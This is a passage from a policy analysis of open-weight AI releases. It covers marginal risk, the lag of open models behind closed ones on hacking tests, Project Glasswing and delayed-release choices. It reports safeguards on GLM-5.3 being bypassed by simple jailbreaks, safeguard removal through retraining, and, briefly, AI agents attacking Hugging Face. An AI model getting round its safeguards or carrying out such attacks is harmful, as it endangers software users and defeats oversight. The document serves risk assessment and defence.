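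Open releases may also speed up the race. Each one gives every other developer a better starting point, and the leaders have to move faster to keep offering models that customers will pay for. But cheap open models reduce the income that leaders use to fund their next training runs. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### From "AI cannot be halted" to "distribute it"

Some people argue that developers should give AI to everyone because nobody can stop it. Even if nobody can stop it, that conclusion follows only if delaying access, or deciding who gets it first, would do no good.

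That premise is often false. Suppose attackers will eventually get a new hacking capability whatever anyone does, but defenders get it six months earlier. If defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, fewer than 2% are still vulnerable when attackers get the capability, so the delay prevents nearly all the damage. If they repair only 5% a month, 74% are still vulnerable, and the delay prevents about a quarter of the damage. It prevents none if defenders repair nothing in those six months.

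Slowing the frontier can work as well, at least where open developers depend on distillation.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful case, distinguishing nonproliferation, which limits how many people can get powerful AI, from resilience, which limits the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose most nonproliferation because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, and because a society that relies on one barrier is unprepared when it fails. In their more recent essay, they estimate that restrictions keep capabilities from the public for a few months at most. They would rather spend money on screening DNA orders, paying people who report software flaws and helping hospitals test their own systems.

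They also accept that short restrictions can help by giving defenders time to prepare. The delay matters only if someone uses it to build defences. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases make society more resilient if AI stays under human control, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend cautiously encouraging competition through open models and being ready to change course, though a new policy would not recall weights already published.

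In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander believes that delay works but would still leave open models alone for now. He expects hacking with open models to cause visible damage long before it causes a catastrophe, and governments to react strongly to that damage. He would rather save political support for the risk of an AI takeover, which may give no warning, than use it up campaigning for a ban before the damage occurs. He admits bioterrorism might give no warning either, because attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast.

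The power and independence arguments don't depend on the claim that AI is unstoppable. Even if governments could easily halt AI development, people would still have to decide who may use the models that already exist.

### Sharing AI without releasing weights

Developers and governments can also spread AI in ways that keep the weights private.

| What they share | What more people get | What stays with a few |
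|---|---|---|
| Open weights | One version of a model, to use and adapt | Most chips and the next version |
| Cheap service access | Use of a current model | Weights, chips and the power to refuse |
| Public computing power | The means to run and train models | The best models, unless developers share those too |
| Research | Methods and evidence about safety | Weights and most chips |
| Plan A's mix | Use, research, some computing power and income | Weights |

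Cheap access to a hosted model spreads fastest, because people need only a phone. Much of what Zuckerberg promises is this kind of access. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra computing power. This could spread most of the economic benefits, but it would do little for users' independence because Meta would still run the model.

Public computing power would help people who can download a model's weights but lack the chips to run it. If a government bought chips and lent them out, universities and startups could run large open models and train modest ones. The letter's request for wider access to computing power is therefore one of its better ideas, and it doesn't require anyone to publish a frontier model. However, the officials who allocate the chips would gain some power.

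Sharing research does the most to allow scrutiny. Plan A would make companies publish their research and would also let anyone buy computing time in the guarded data centres that hold the weights. Buyers could run experiments on unfinished models with the same access as the company's own researchers. Outsiders could then follow every step of the training and check for hidden loyalties.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would protect the weights partly by limiting the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second and publishing a copy of all of it. Astral Codex Ten says stealing weights over such a slow connection would take decades, but a two-terabyte file would take only 23 days at one megabyte per second. The protection therefore depends on people noticing the theft in the public record, or on a much lower limit.

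Plan A combines this openness with its slowdown. People everywhere could use the permitted models. Most everyday use could be private, but the data centres would keep records of high-risk work such as research relevant to pandemics. Only models behind the frontier would offer full privacy, so Gladstein's activist would have to use an older one. The plan would also share the income from AI through a "citizen's dividend", which in its scenario starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033.

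Supporters of sharing research expect it to weaken the race, since a company gains little from an algorithm that its rivals can read the same day. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts this, because being first would still bring an advantage, and warns that people could use newly published methods to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Keeping new weights secret would not prevent that, so sharing research carries some of the same risk as releasing a model.

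The greatest obstacle is that companies would have to give up their most valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The METR staff member who praises the idea in Planned Obsolescence calls it "a very tall order" and expects a more limited system in which outside auditors see the research and report on it publicly.

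## Measuring the risk that an open release adds

A criminal who downloads a new model may get only what a search engine, an older model or a hired hacker could have provided. In that case the release does little harm, however alarming the model's answers look. Marginal risk is only the harm that a release adds, so any estimate depends on what one compares the release with.

### How to work out marginal risk

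In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues adapted a method that computer security experts use to analyse threats. It comes down to five steps:

1. Name the harm, who would cause it and how.
2. Set the baseline, meaning what those people can already do without the model and how well existing defences stop them.
3. Measure what the model adds to that baseline.
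4. Count the new defences that people could build in response, including ones that use the same model.
5. State the assumptions and how uncertain the answer is.

Kapoor and colleagues reached very different conclusions about two examples in their paper. The first was the automated search for software flaws, which attackers and defenders had long been able to do with free tools. In early 2024, the researchers knew of no case in which a criminal had successfully used an open model for this, so they judged the marginal risk to be low.

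The second was fake sexual images of real people. People had been able to make such images with photo editors for years, but open models let people with no skill make them of a particular person, sometimes on a phone. People had already made vast numbers of them, and no defence looked likely to work well. The marginal risk here was considerable, and these images remain some of the clearest evidence that people misuse open models.

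Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right that open models are dangerous, but it can't show that they increased the existing danger.

The baseline should include what will happen soon as well as what people can do today. Suppose that a new open model would add $10 million a month in damage, and that a rival will publish an equally capable one in three months. The release then adds $30 million in damage, because the same monthly damage would have started three months later anyway. But if two developers each expect the other to publish, both can conclude that their own release adds almost nothing, and both may publish when neither would have done so alone.

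### When small steps add up

The main objection to judging releases this way is that each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new open model raises the expected damage from hacking by 10% over the last, each release passes a test that allows a 10% increase, but after 12 releases the expected damage has more than tripled.

The steps between recent open models have been much larger than that. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, uses a test called ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model's score depends on how far it gets towards taking control of the browser. GLM-5.2, the leading open model in June 2026, scored 21% in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI later found that Kimi K3, the next open model to take the lead, scored 32%. Two more steps of 11 percentage points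 would bring open models close to the 57% that Claude Mythos Preview scored.

An assessor can catch this by also comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2026. This method has the opposite fault, because it counts the risk from everything others have published since that date against the latest developer. Comparing with the last release suits a developer deciding whether to publish one model. A government deciding whether to allow a series of models needs the fixed-date comparison, and should account for any improvement in defences since then.

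Neither comparison is enough to decide whether to release a model openly. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of a release and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban a customer, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. During that time, Z.ai could still decide not to release them.

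People can run a downloaded model on their own machines, on rented servers or through a company that hosts models. A hosting company knows which models it runs and could help look for misuse, but a criminal can run the model elsewhere. Licences also do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it.

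Users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, sometimes without meaning to. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for ordinary work, and standard tests often missed the change.

Some safeguards are weak even before anyone retrains the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused to build an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in ten test tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and CAISI had judged the earlier GLM-5.2 moderately robust to publicly known jailbreaks.

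If users can remove the safeguards, a test of the model as published understates the danger. OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. It may have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open models.

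This is a better design than testing refusals, but stronger open models have been released since. On Epoch AI's general capability index, gpt-oss scored 141 and o3 scored 147, while the open model Kimi K2.6 had reached 152 by April 2026. The finding that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 therefore offers no reassurance about today's open models, and someone would have to repeat the experiment on them.

A more durable safeguard may be to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, and the filtering did not measurably reduce their ability in other subjects. But the models could still use dangerous information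 if someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool.

Filtering is also likely to work better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model. But a model's hacking ability comes largely from its skill at reading and writing software, which is also what most customers pay for.

### How far open models lag behind

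Researchers estimate the open-weight lag by giving an open model a set of tests, finding the closed model that did equally well, and measuring the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a detailed example.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also tested models in simulated company networks. Breaking fully into one of these takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

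*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index, which combines many kinds of test. The table shows the paper's figure alongside others from 2026, including two listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Measured by | Open models | Kind of task | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Leading models since January | General | 4 months |
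| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models in September | Understanding pictures of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

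*Open Questions On Open Weights* (Scott Alexander, August 2026) gives a figure of about six months, which is near the middle of this range and sensible for general use. For planning defences against hackers, four months is a safer assumption because some of the tests point to it.

Alexander also wrote that the lag had stayed the same for several years, which is harder to defend. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI of five to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI measured six to ten months through most of 2025. On Epoch AI's general index, though, the lag grew slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The evidence doesn't support a confident forecast of whether the lag will grow or shrink.

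The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. The lag may look shorter on public benchmarks because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on questions already on the internet. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model matched the best closed models on public mathematics tests, where nearly every model scored above 95%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

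A model's ability also varies between hacking skills. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack, it scored 21%, about half of GPT-5.5's score. Defenders mostly need to find flaws and investigate break-ins, so GLM-5.2 may have helped them more than it helped attackers.

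That advantage may not have lasted. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview in April. About five months after that jump, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it in one set of tests. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance.

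Price matters as well as capability. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could run DeepSeek's model 840 times and Claude fewer than 12 times. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in each run, but an attack that works one time in 20 is more likely than not to work at least once in 14 attempts.

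Failed attempts can set off alarms in a real network, though, and AISI's simulations had no defenders watching. The same caution applies to a test by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

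### The missing wave of attacks

If GLM-5.3 is so capable and its safeguards so weak, we would expect criminals to be using it. But by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Blanco takes this observation from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models.

The lack of reported attacks in the month after the release somewhat weakens the case that it added risk. If the model had let thousands of amateurs break into companies, security firms would probably have noticed the damage, even without knowing its cause. But a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and a few skilled groups could have used it without attracting attention. A person who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker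 used. Misuse of a closed model is more likely to be discovered because its developer can search its own records.

Researchers have a better chance of measuring an open release's effect on hacking than on bioterrorism. Criminals attack computers every day, so an increase would eventually show up in insurance claims and police reports. Biological attacks are so rare that years could pass without one, whether or not open models had made them easier.

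### Repairing software and protecting people

Defenders can permanently remove a flaw from a program, and the best models have made this much faster. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fixing such flaws leaves fewer for people to exploit with a stronger open model.

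But a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it turned eight of them into working exploits. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could also build exploits, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

Suppose half of the users who still have the old version install the update each week. If attackers need 30 days to work out the flaw from the fix, only 5% of users are still exposed by then. If a model lets them do it in one day, 91% of users are still exposed. Mozilla could reduce the danger by publishing its fixes only when the update is ready and by installing updates automatically. These measures work well for browsers but less well for hospitals, which often install updates late. A critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.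 On safety, it didn’t* makes this point about hospitals, noting that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week.

Defenders can patch software by sending out an update, but they would need time to produce and distribute a vaccine against a new virus, even if they had a much better model than the attackers. The same amount of help from an open model is therefore more dangerous in biology than in hacking, as long as it removes an obstacle that was actually stopping someone.

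It is unclear whether an open release adds to the risk of a biological attack. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for one. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, which fits Frank's point that an attacker also needs a laboratory and practical skill. The models in those studies are now far out of date, but the point about obstacles still matters because a model that answers questions well may be much less useful in a laboratory.

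In a newer biology test in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, so detailed but wrong answers also counted. To measure marginal risk, researchers would have to remove the model's safeguards and then compare how people perform on realistic tasks with and without it.

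### Whether the warning would come in time

Alexander expects early, limited disasters to make governments act, probably even in biology. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. Since the median biological attack by people outside government has killed nobody, an early AI-assisted attack might kill only one or two people. He argues that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, in reply to the objection that no attack might happen between those two stages.

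We can test that reply with rough numbers. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes two months, the increase takes 18 months. With an average of one AI-assisted attempt every two years, the chance of at least one in that period is 53%. With an average of two a year, it is 95%. These inputs are guesses, but the results show how heavily the argument depends on attacks becoming more frequent.

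Even a conclusive warning might come too late, because published weights can't be recalled. Governments have to act before someone publishes a dangerous model, which may be well before anyone uses one. If a law takes a year to pass after the first small attack, the effectiveness of attacks will have doubled six more times, a 64-fold increase, and every model published during that year will stay in circulation.

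The first warning came in July, when OpenAI's agents, running on a closed model, attacked Hugging Face. By early December, Congress had not passed a law in response. The White House did set up a voluntary scheme to review frontier models for hacking risk, but in August it reportedly didn't cover open models. Governments can act faster when a model can be switched off, as in June, when the Commerce Department took three days to act against Claude Fable 5.

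An American ban would also not apply to the Chinese developers that publish most of the leading open models. A law could stop American companies from hosting these models, but a criminal could still download them from abroad. Alexander's forecast would hold only if the Chinese government reacted too.

Alexander's view is reasonable for hacking. The damage is likely to come as many separate attacks, some of them small, and defenders learn from each one what to repair. A late ban would still keep the next model from being published, and the models already published would become less dangerous as defenders fixed the flaws those models could find.

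His argument is much weaker for biology, where a dangerous model would stay dangerous until countries had built better defences. But a government can get a warning before anyone is harmed. If open models are about six months behind closed ones, tests of today's closed models give a rough idea of what anyone will be able to download in six months. Most laws take longer than that to pass, so lawmakers would have to decide beforehand which test results should trigger a restriction.

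## Choosing between open release, delayed release and restricted access

A developer that withholds a model's weights can at most give defenders a capability before attackers get it. It can't keep that capability scarce forever. Whether withholding the weights is worthwhile depends on how long the head start lasts and what defenders do with it.

### Adaptation buffers

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems people build and how those systems spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It therefore recommends that society also adapt to AI. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, develops this idea by focusing on timing. She calls the time lag between frontier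 models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

The buffer always runs out, because a given capability keeps getting cheaper even while the best models get more expensive. A government trying to keep that capability from everyone would have to watch more people every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually, anyone with a large plot of land would be under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

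The months in which attackers have the capability and defenders are not ready are:

exposure = time defenders need − time until attackers get the capability

If the result is negative, there is no exposure. Suppose that an open equivalent of a new closed model will arrive in six months and defenders need nine, which leaves three months of exposure. To close that gap, defenders could finish in six months, or developers and governments could delay the open equivalent by three. Forecasters can also help by warning defenders of a capability early enough for them to start before the model is finished. Gaining one month in each of these three ways would also close the gap.

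Delaying release works only if defenders can finish preparing in the time a delay can realistically provide. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, which is long enough to repair many programs. The defenses Toner suggests for biology, including a universal flu vaccine and factories that can quickly expand production, could take years. A new technique could also suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, ending that preparation time without any new release.

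Toner doesn't apply the idea to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more hopeful. If the leading closed models are aligned, they will have about six months to warn people and prepare before a dangerous open model catches up. But someone has to align the closed models first, and Scott Alexander, the essay's author, says nobody currently knows how.

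### A ban on open releases in one country

Suppose a country's own open developers trail the frontier by four months and foreign ones trail by seven. Without a domestic ban on open releases, criminals can download a frontier capability four months after it first appears. With the ban, they have to wait for the foreign version, so the ban delays them by at most three months. If the foreign developers trail by four months and the domestic ones by seven, the ban doesn't delay criminals at all.

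In 2026, the best open-weight models have come from China, first GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, then Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban on American open releases would therefore give defenders no extra time, although it could still stop an American company from publishing something better than the Chinese models. A narrower rule would also prevent that by covering only models that, with their safeguards removed, are more dangerous than anything people can already download.

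Forbidding Americans to use Chinese models would not help much either. Brookings compares the idea to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice at home while Chinese makers took over markets abroad. A ban on models would be harder to enforce than the tariffs, because a file is much harder to stop at the border than a car.

Defenders get more time only if the best open models arrive later, wherever they come from. Chip controls, action against distillation, or a ban with more members may delay them. For example, suppose China's open models would trail by five months if it stayed outside a ban, and the best developer outside the ban after China joined would trail by 14. China's joining would then give defenders nine more months.

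### Project Glasswing

The largest experiment in restricted access so far began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The flaws it had found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could secure their own systems. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

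In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. By that estimate, the project's roughly 200 members were at most 0.1% of those who needed access.

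| Date in 2026 | Who could use a comparable model | Time since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic | None |
| End of April | OpenAI's customers, with safeguards (GPT-5.5) | 3 weeks |
| June 9 | Anthropic's customers, with safeguards (Claude Fable 5) | 9 weeks |
| End of August | Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 | Almost 5 months |
| November | Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 7 months |

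Another closed model caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. OpenAI could still block dangerous requests and ban customers, so this mattered less than it seems. Some people argued that the fuss over Mythos was exaggerated, pointing out that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch.

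Downloadable models are the better measure of the head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview in one set of exploit tests, took less than three months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, found that the Kimi model had caught up with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks. The Kimi model refused none of the tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. As in AISI's earlier tests, the networks had no human defenders.

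Some critics doubt that the capability was scarce. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the flaw analyses that Anthropic had presented. But explaining a known flaw is easier than finding it or building an attack from it. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in building attacks, but was unsure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. If so, the restriction was better targeted than its critics suggest, because it withheld the skill that attackers need most while defenders could already find many flaws with public models.

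### What defenders did with the time

By late May, confirming flaws, writing fixes and getting users to install them had become harder than finding the flaws. Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks. Several volunteers who maintain open-source programs were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

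The backlog then grew. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the flaws, or 12%, had been fixed, according to its public dashboard (2026). That was up from 421 around the start of September, or about 100 more fixes a month. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the rest. The real wait should be shorter, since some reports are false alarms or too minor to matter, and Anthropic doesn't learn of every fix. But it's still far longer than the five months before GLM-5.3.

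Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's figures after almost five months. The dashboard then showed 421 fixes, but the detailed ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a program's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat a count from a public ledger. The maintainers' lower ratings are partly good news, because they mean fewer of the unrepaired flaws are dangerous.

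Companies with paid staff did much better. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing a company's own programs, customers fixed over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. The two totals may cover flaws of very different severity, but they suggest that Anthropic could have made better use of the head start by spending less on free use of the model and more on people to write and check the fixes. It moved in that direction in August with a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, though this too is paid in Claude credits.

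### The complaint that Anthropic chose the winners

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI was vetting defenders for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. The two companies were in effect deciding which security firms could offer customers the best tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among Anthropic's launch partners. A smaller rival without access could lose business to them, however good its staff were.

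Anthropic had a defensible reason for most of its choices. It estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on any one of them could affect more than 100 million people. If only a few organisations can have a model, it makes sense to start with those whose software everyone else uses. But Anthropic was also selling the model to the organisations it chose, which had to pay once their free credits ran out. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. That would address the conflict of interest better than any choice Anthropic could make itself.

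Since then, Anthropic has widened access in two ways. In October, it divided its programme for vetted security staff into three tiers, so teams can apply for the access they need. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described products that give users the model's results without access to the model. A hospital's security software might use Mythos 5 to produce a list of suggested fixes, but nobody at the hospital could ask the model to write an attack.

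A supplier can scan customers' code with the model and send them a list of flaws, without giving them direct access to the model. This reaches small organisations sooner and is safer than direct access, but an attacker might submit a copy of someone else's open-source program and use the list to exploit it. The supplier therefore has to check that customers own what they scan, which is difficult when the same code is in thousands of products.

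### The choices and their warning signs

| Choice | When it makes sense | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | People can already download something equally dangerous | Users get much more out of the model than testers did; attacks grow faster than repairs |
| Publish after a set delay | Defenders have specific work to finish | An equal model appears first; the date approaches and little is repaired |
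| Publish after tests | Testers can measure the main danger | Every model passes; rivals publish without testing |
| Give vetted users access | Defenders need skills that would also help attackers | Attackers get accounts; lobbying decides who gets in; small organisations keep waiting |
| Do not release | One misuse could kill many people, and no defence will be ready in time | Someone steals the weights; others publish an equal model; the model causes harm from inside the company |

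Immediate release gives people the full benefits of ownership, privacy and outside scrutiny, and no company has to decide who deserves access. But if the warning signs appear afterwards, developers can only act on them in the next release.

A delay has to be long enough for the work it is meant to allow. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and, during that time, launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan programs for flaws. If a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix, defenders would have had time for about one round of repairs, and many users would not have installed them by the end of the delay.

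A developer can make a release depend on test results instead of a date. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, the British and American institutes tested the model together and found it well behind the best models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Western governments can therefore test a Chinese model before anyone can download it, even without a treaty. But they would have had no power to stop the release if the results had been alarming.

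Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe. They found no common standard for this, so one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. American law could set a standard for American companies. Amodei also proposes a power to reverse releases, but it would not work on open weights, so testers would have to finish before publication and try the model with its safeguards removed.

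Vetted access suits hacking better than biology, because defenders can use a model's hacking skills to find vulnerabilities to fix. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, vetting burdens honest users without hindering criminals.

Withholding a model protects the public only if the company also controls its own use of the model, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### One model taken through the decision

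Suppose an American company finishes a model called Heron in January and wants to publish the weights. The numbers that follow are invented.

After testers retrain Heron to remove its safeguards, it builds working attacks from 24 of 40 known flaws, compared with 14 for the best model people can already download. In biology, it adds nothing they can measure. Publishing Heron would make hacking easier, so the company needs to know how long holding it back would keep that capability scarce. The testers expect a Chinese developer to publish an equal model in four months, so a US ban on releasing Heron would delay the spread of that capability by four months at most.

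Next, the company uses Heron to scan widely used programs and asks their maintainers how long repairs would take. The maintainers need six months, or four if the company pays $30 million for extra engineers. Until the repairs are done, criminals will cause $50 million in damage each month that they can download Heron or an equally capable model. Each month without the open version costs users $20 million, because some of them can't send private data to a company's service or afford its prices.

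| Choice | Months of exposure | Damage | Benefits lost | Cost of engineers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 6 | $300 million | None | None | $300 million |
| Publish now and pay for repairs | 4 | $200 million | None | $30 million | $230 million |
| Wait four months | 2 | $100 million | $80 million | None | $180 million |
| Wait four months and pay for repairs | None | None | $80 million | $30 million | $110 million |

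Delaying Heron's release and paying for repairs is the cheapest choice. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the release would do more damage than good each month. After four months it no longer would, because the repairs will be finished and the Chinese model will be available anyway. Never publishing Heron would make nobody safer, and would leave people who want an open model with only the Chinese one.

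During the four months, the company gives Heron to the maintainers and to suppliers to hospitals and power companies. It publishes its criteria and lets an outside body hear appeals from organisations the company turns down. Other customers can buy scans and suggested fixes.

The company also announces in advance what would change the plan. If an equally capable model appears early, the company publishes Heron at once, since waiting no longer protects anyone. If fewer than half the repairs are done after two months, it hires more engineers, because delaying Heron would not delay the Chinese model. It extends the delay only if the repairs are unfinished and the Chinese model is late.

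The answer would change if tests showed that Heron could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and if vaccines and the screening of DNA orders would take three years to prepare. A four-month delay would leave 32 months without those defenses, so the company should not publish Heron at all. The Chinese model would still arrive in four months, so the American government would have to show Beijing the test results and ask it to keep that model closed too. This is a much smaller request than a halt to AI development, and China has its own reason to agree, since a virus released by terrorists would not stay in one country.
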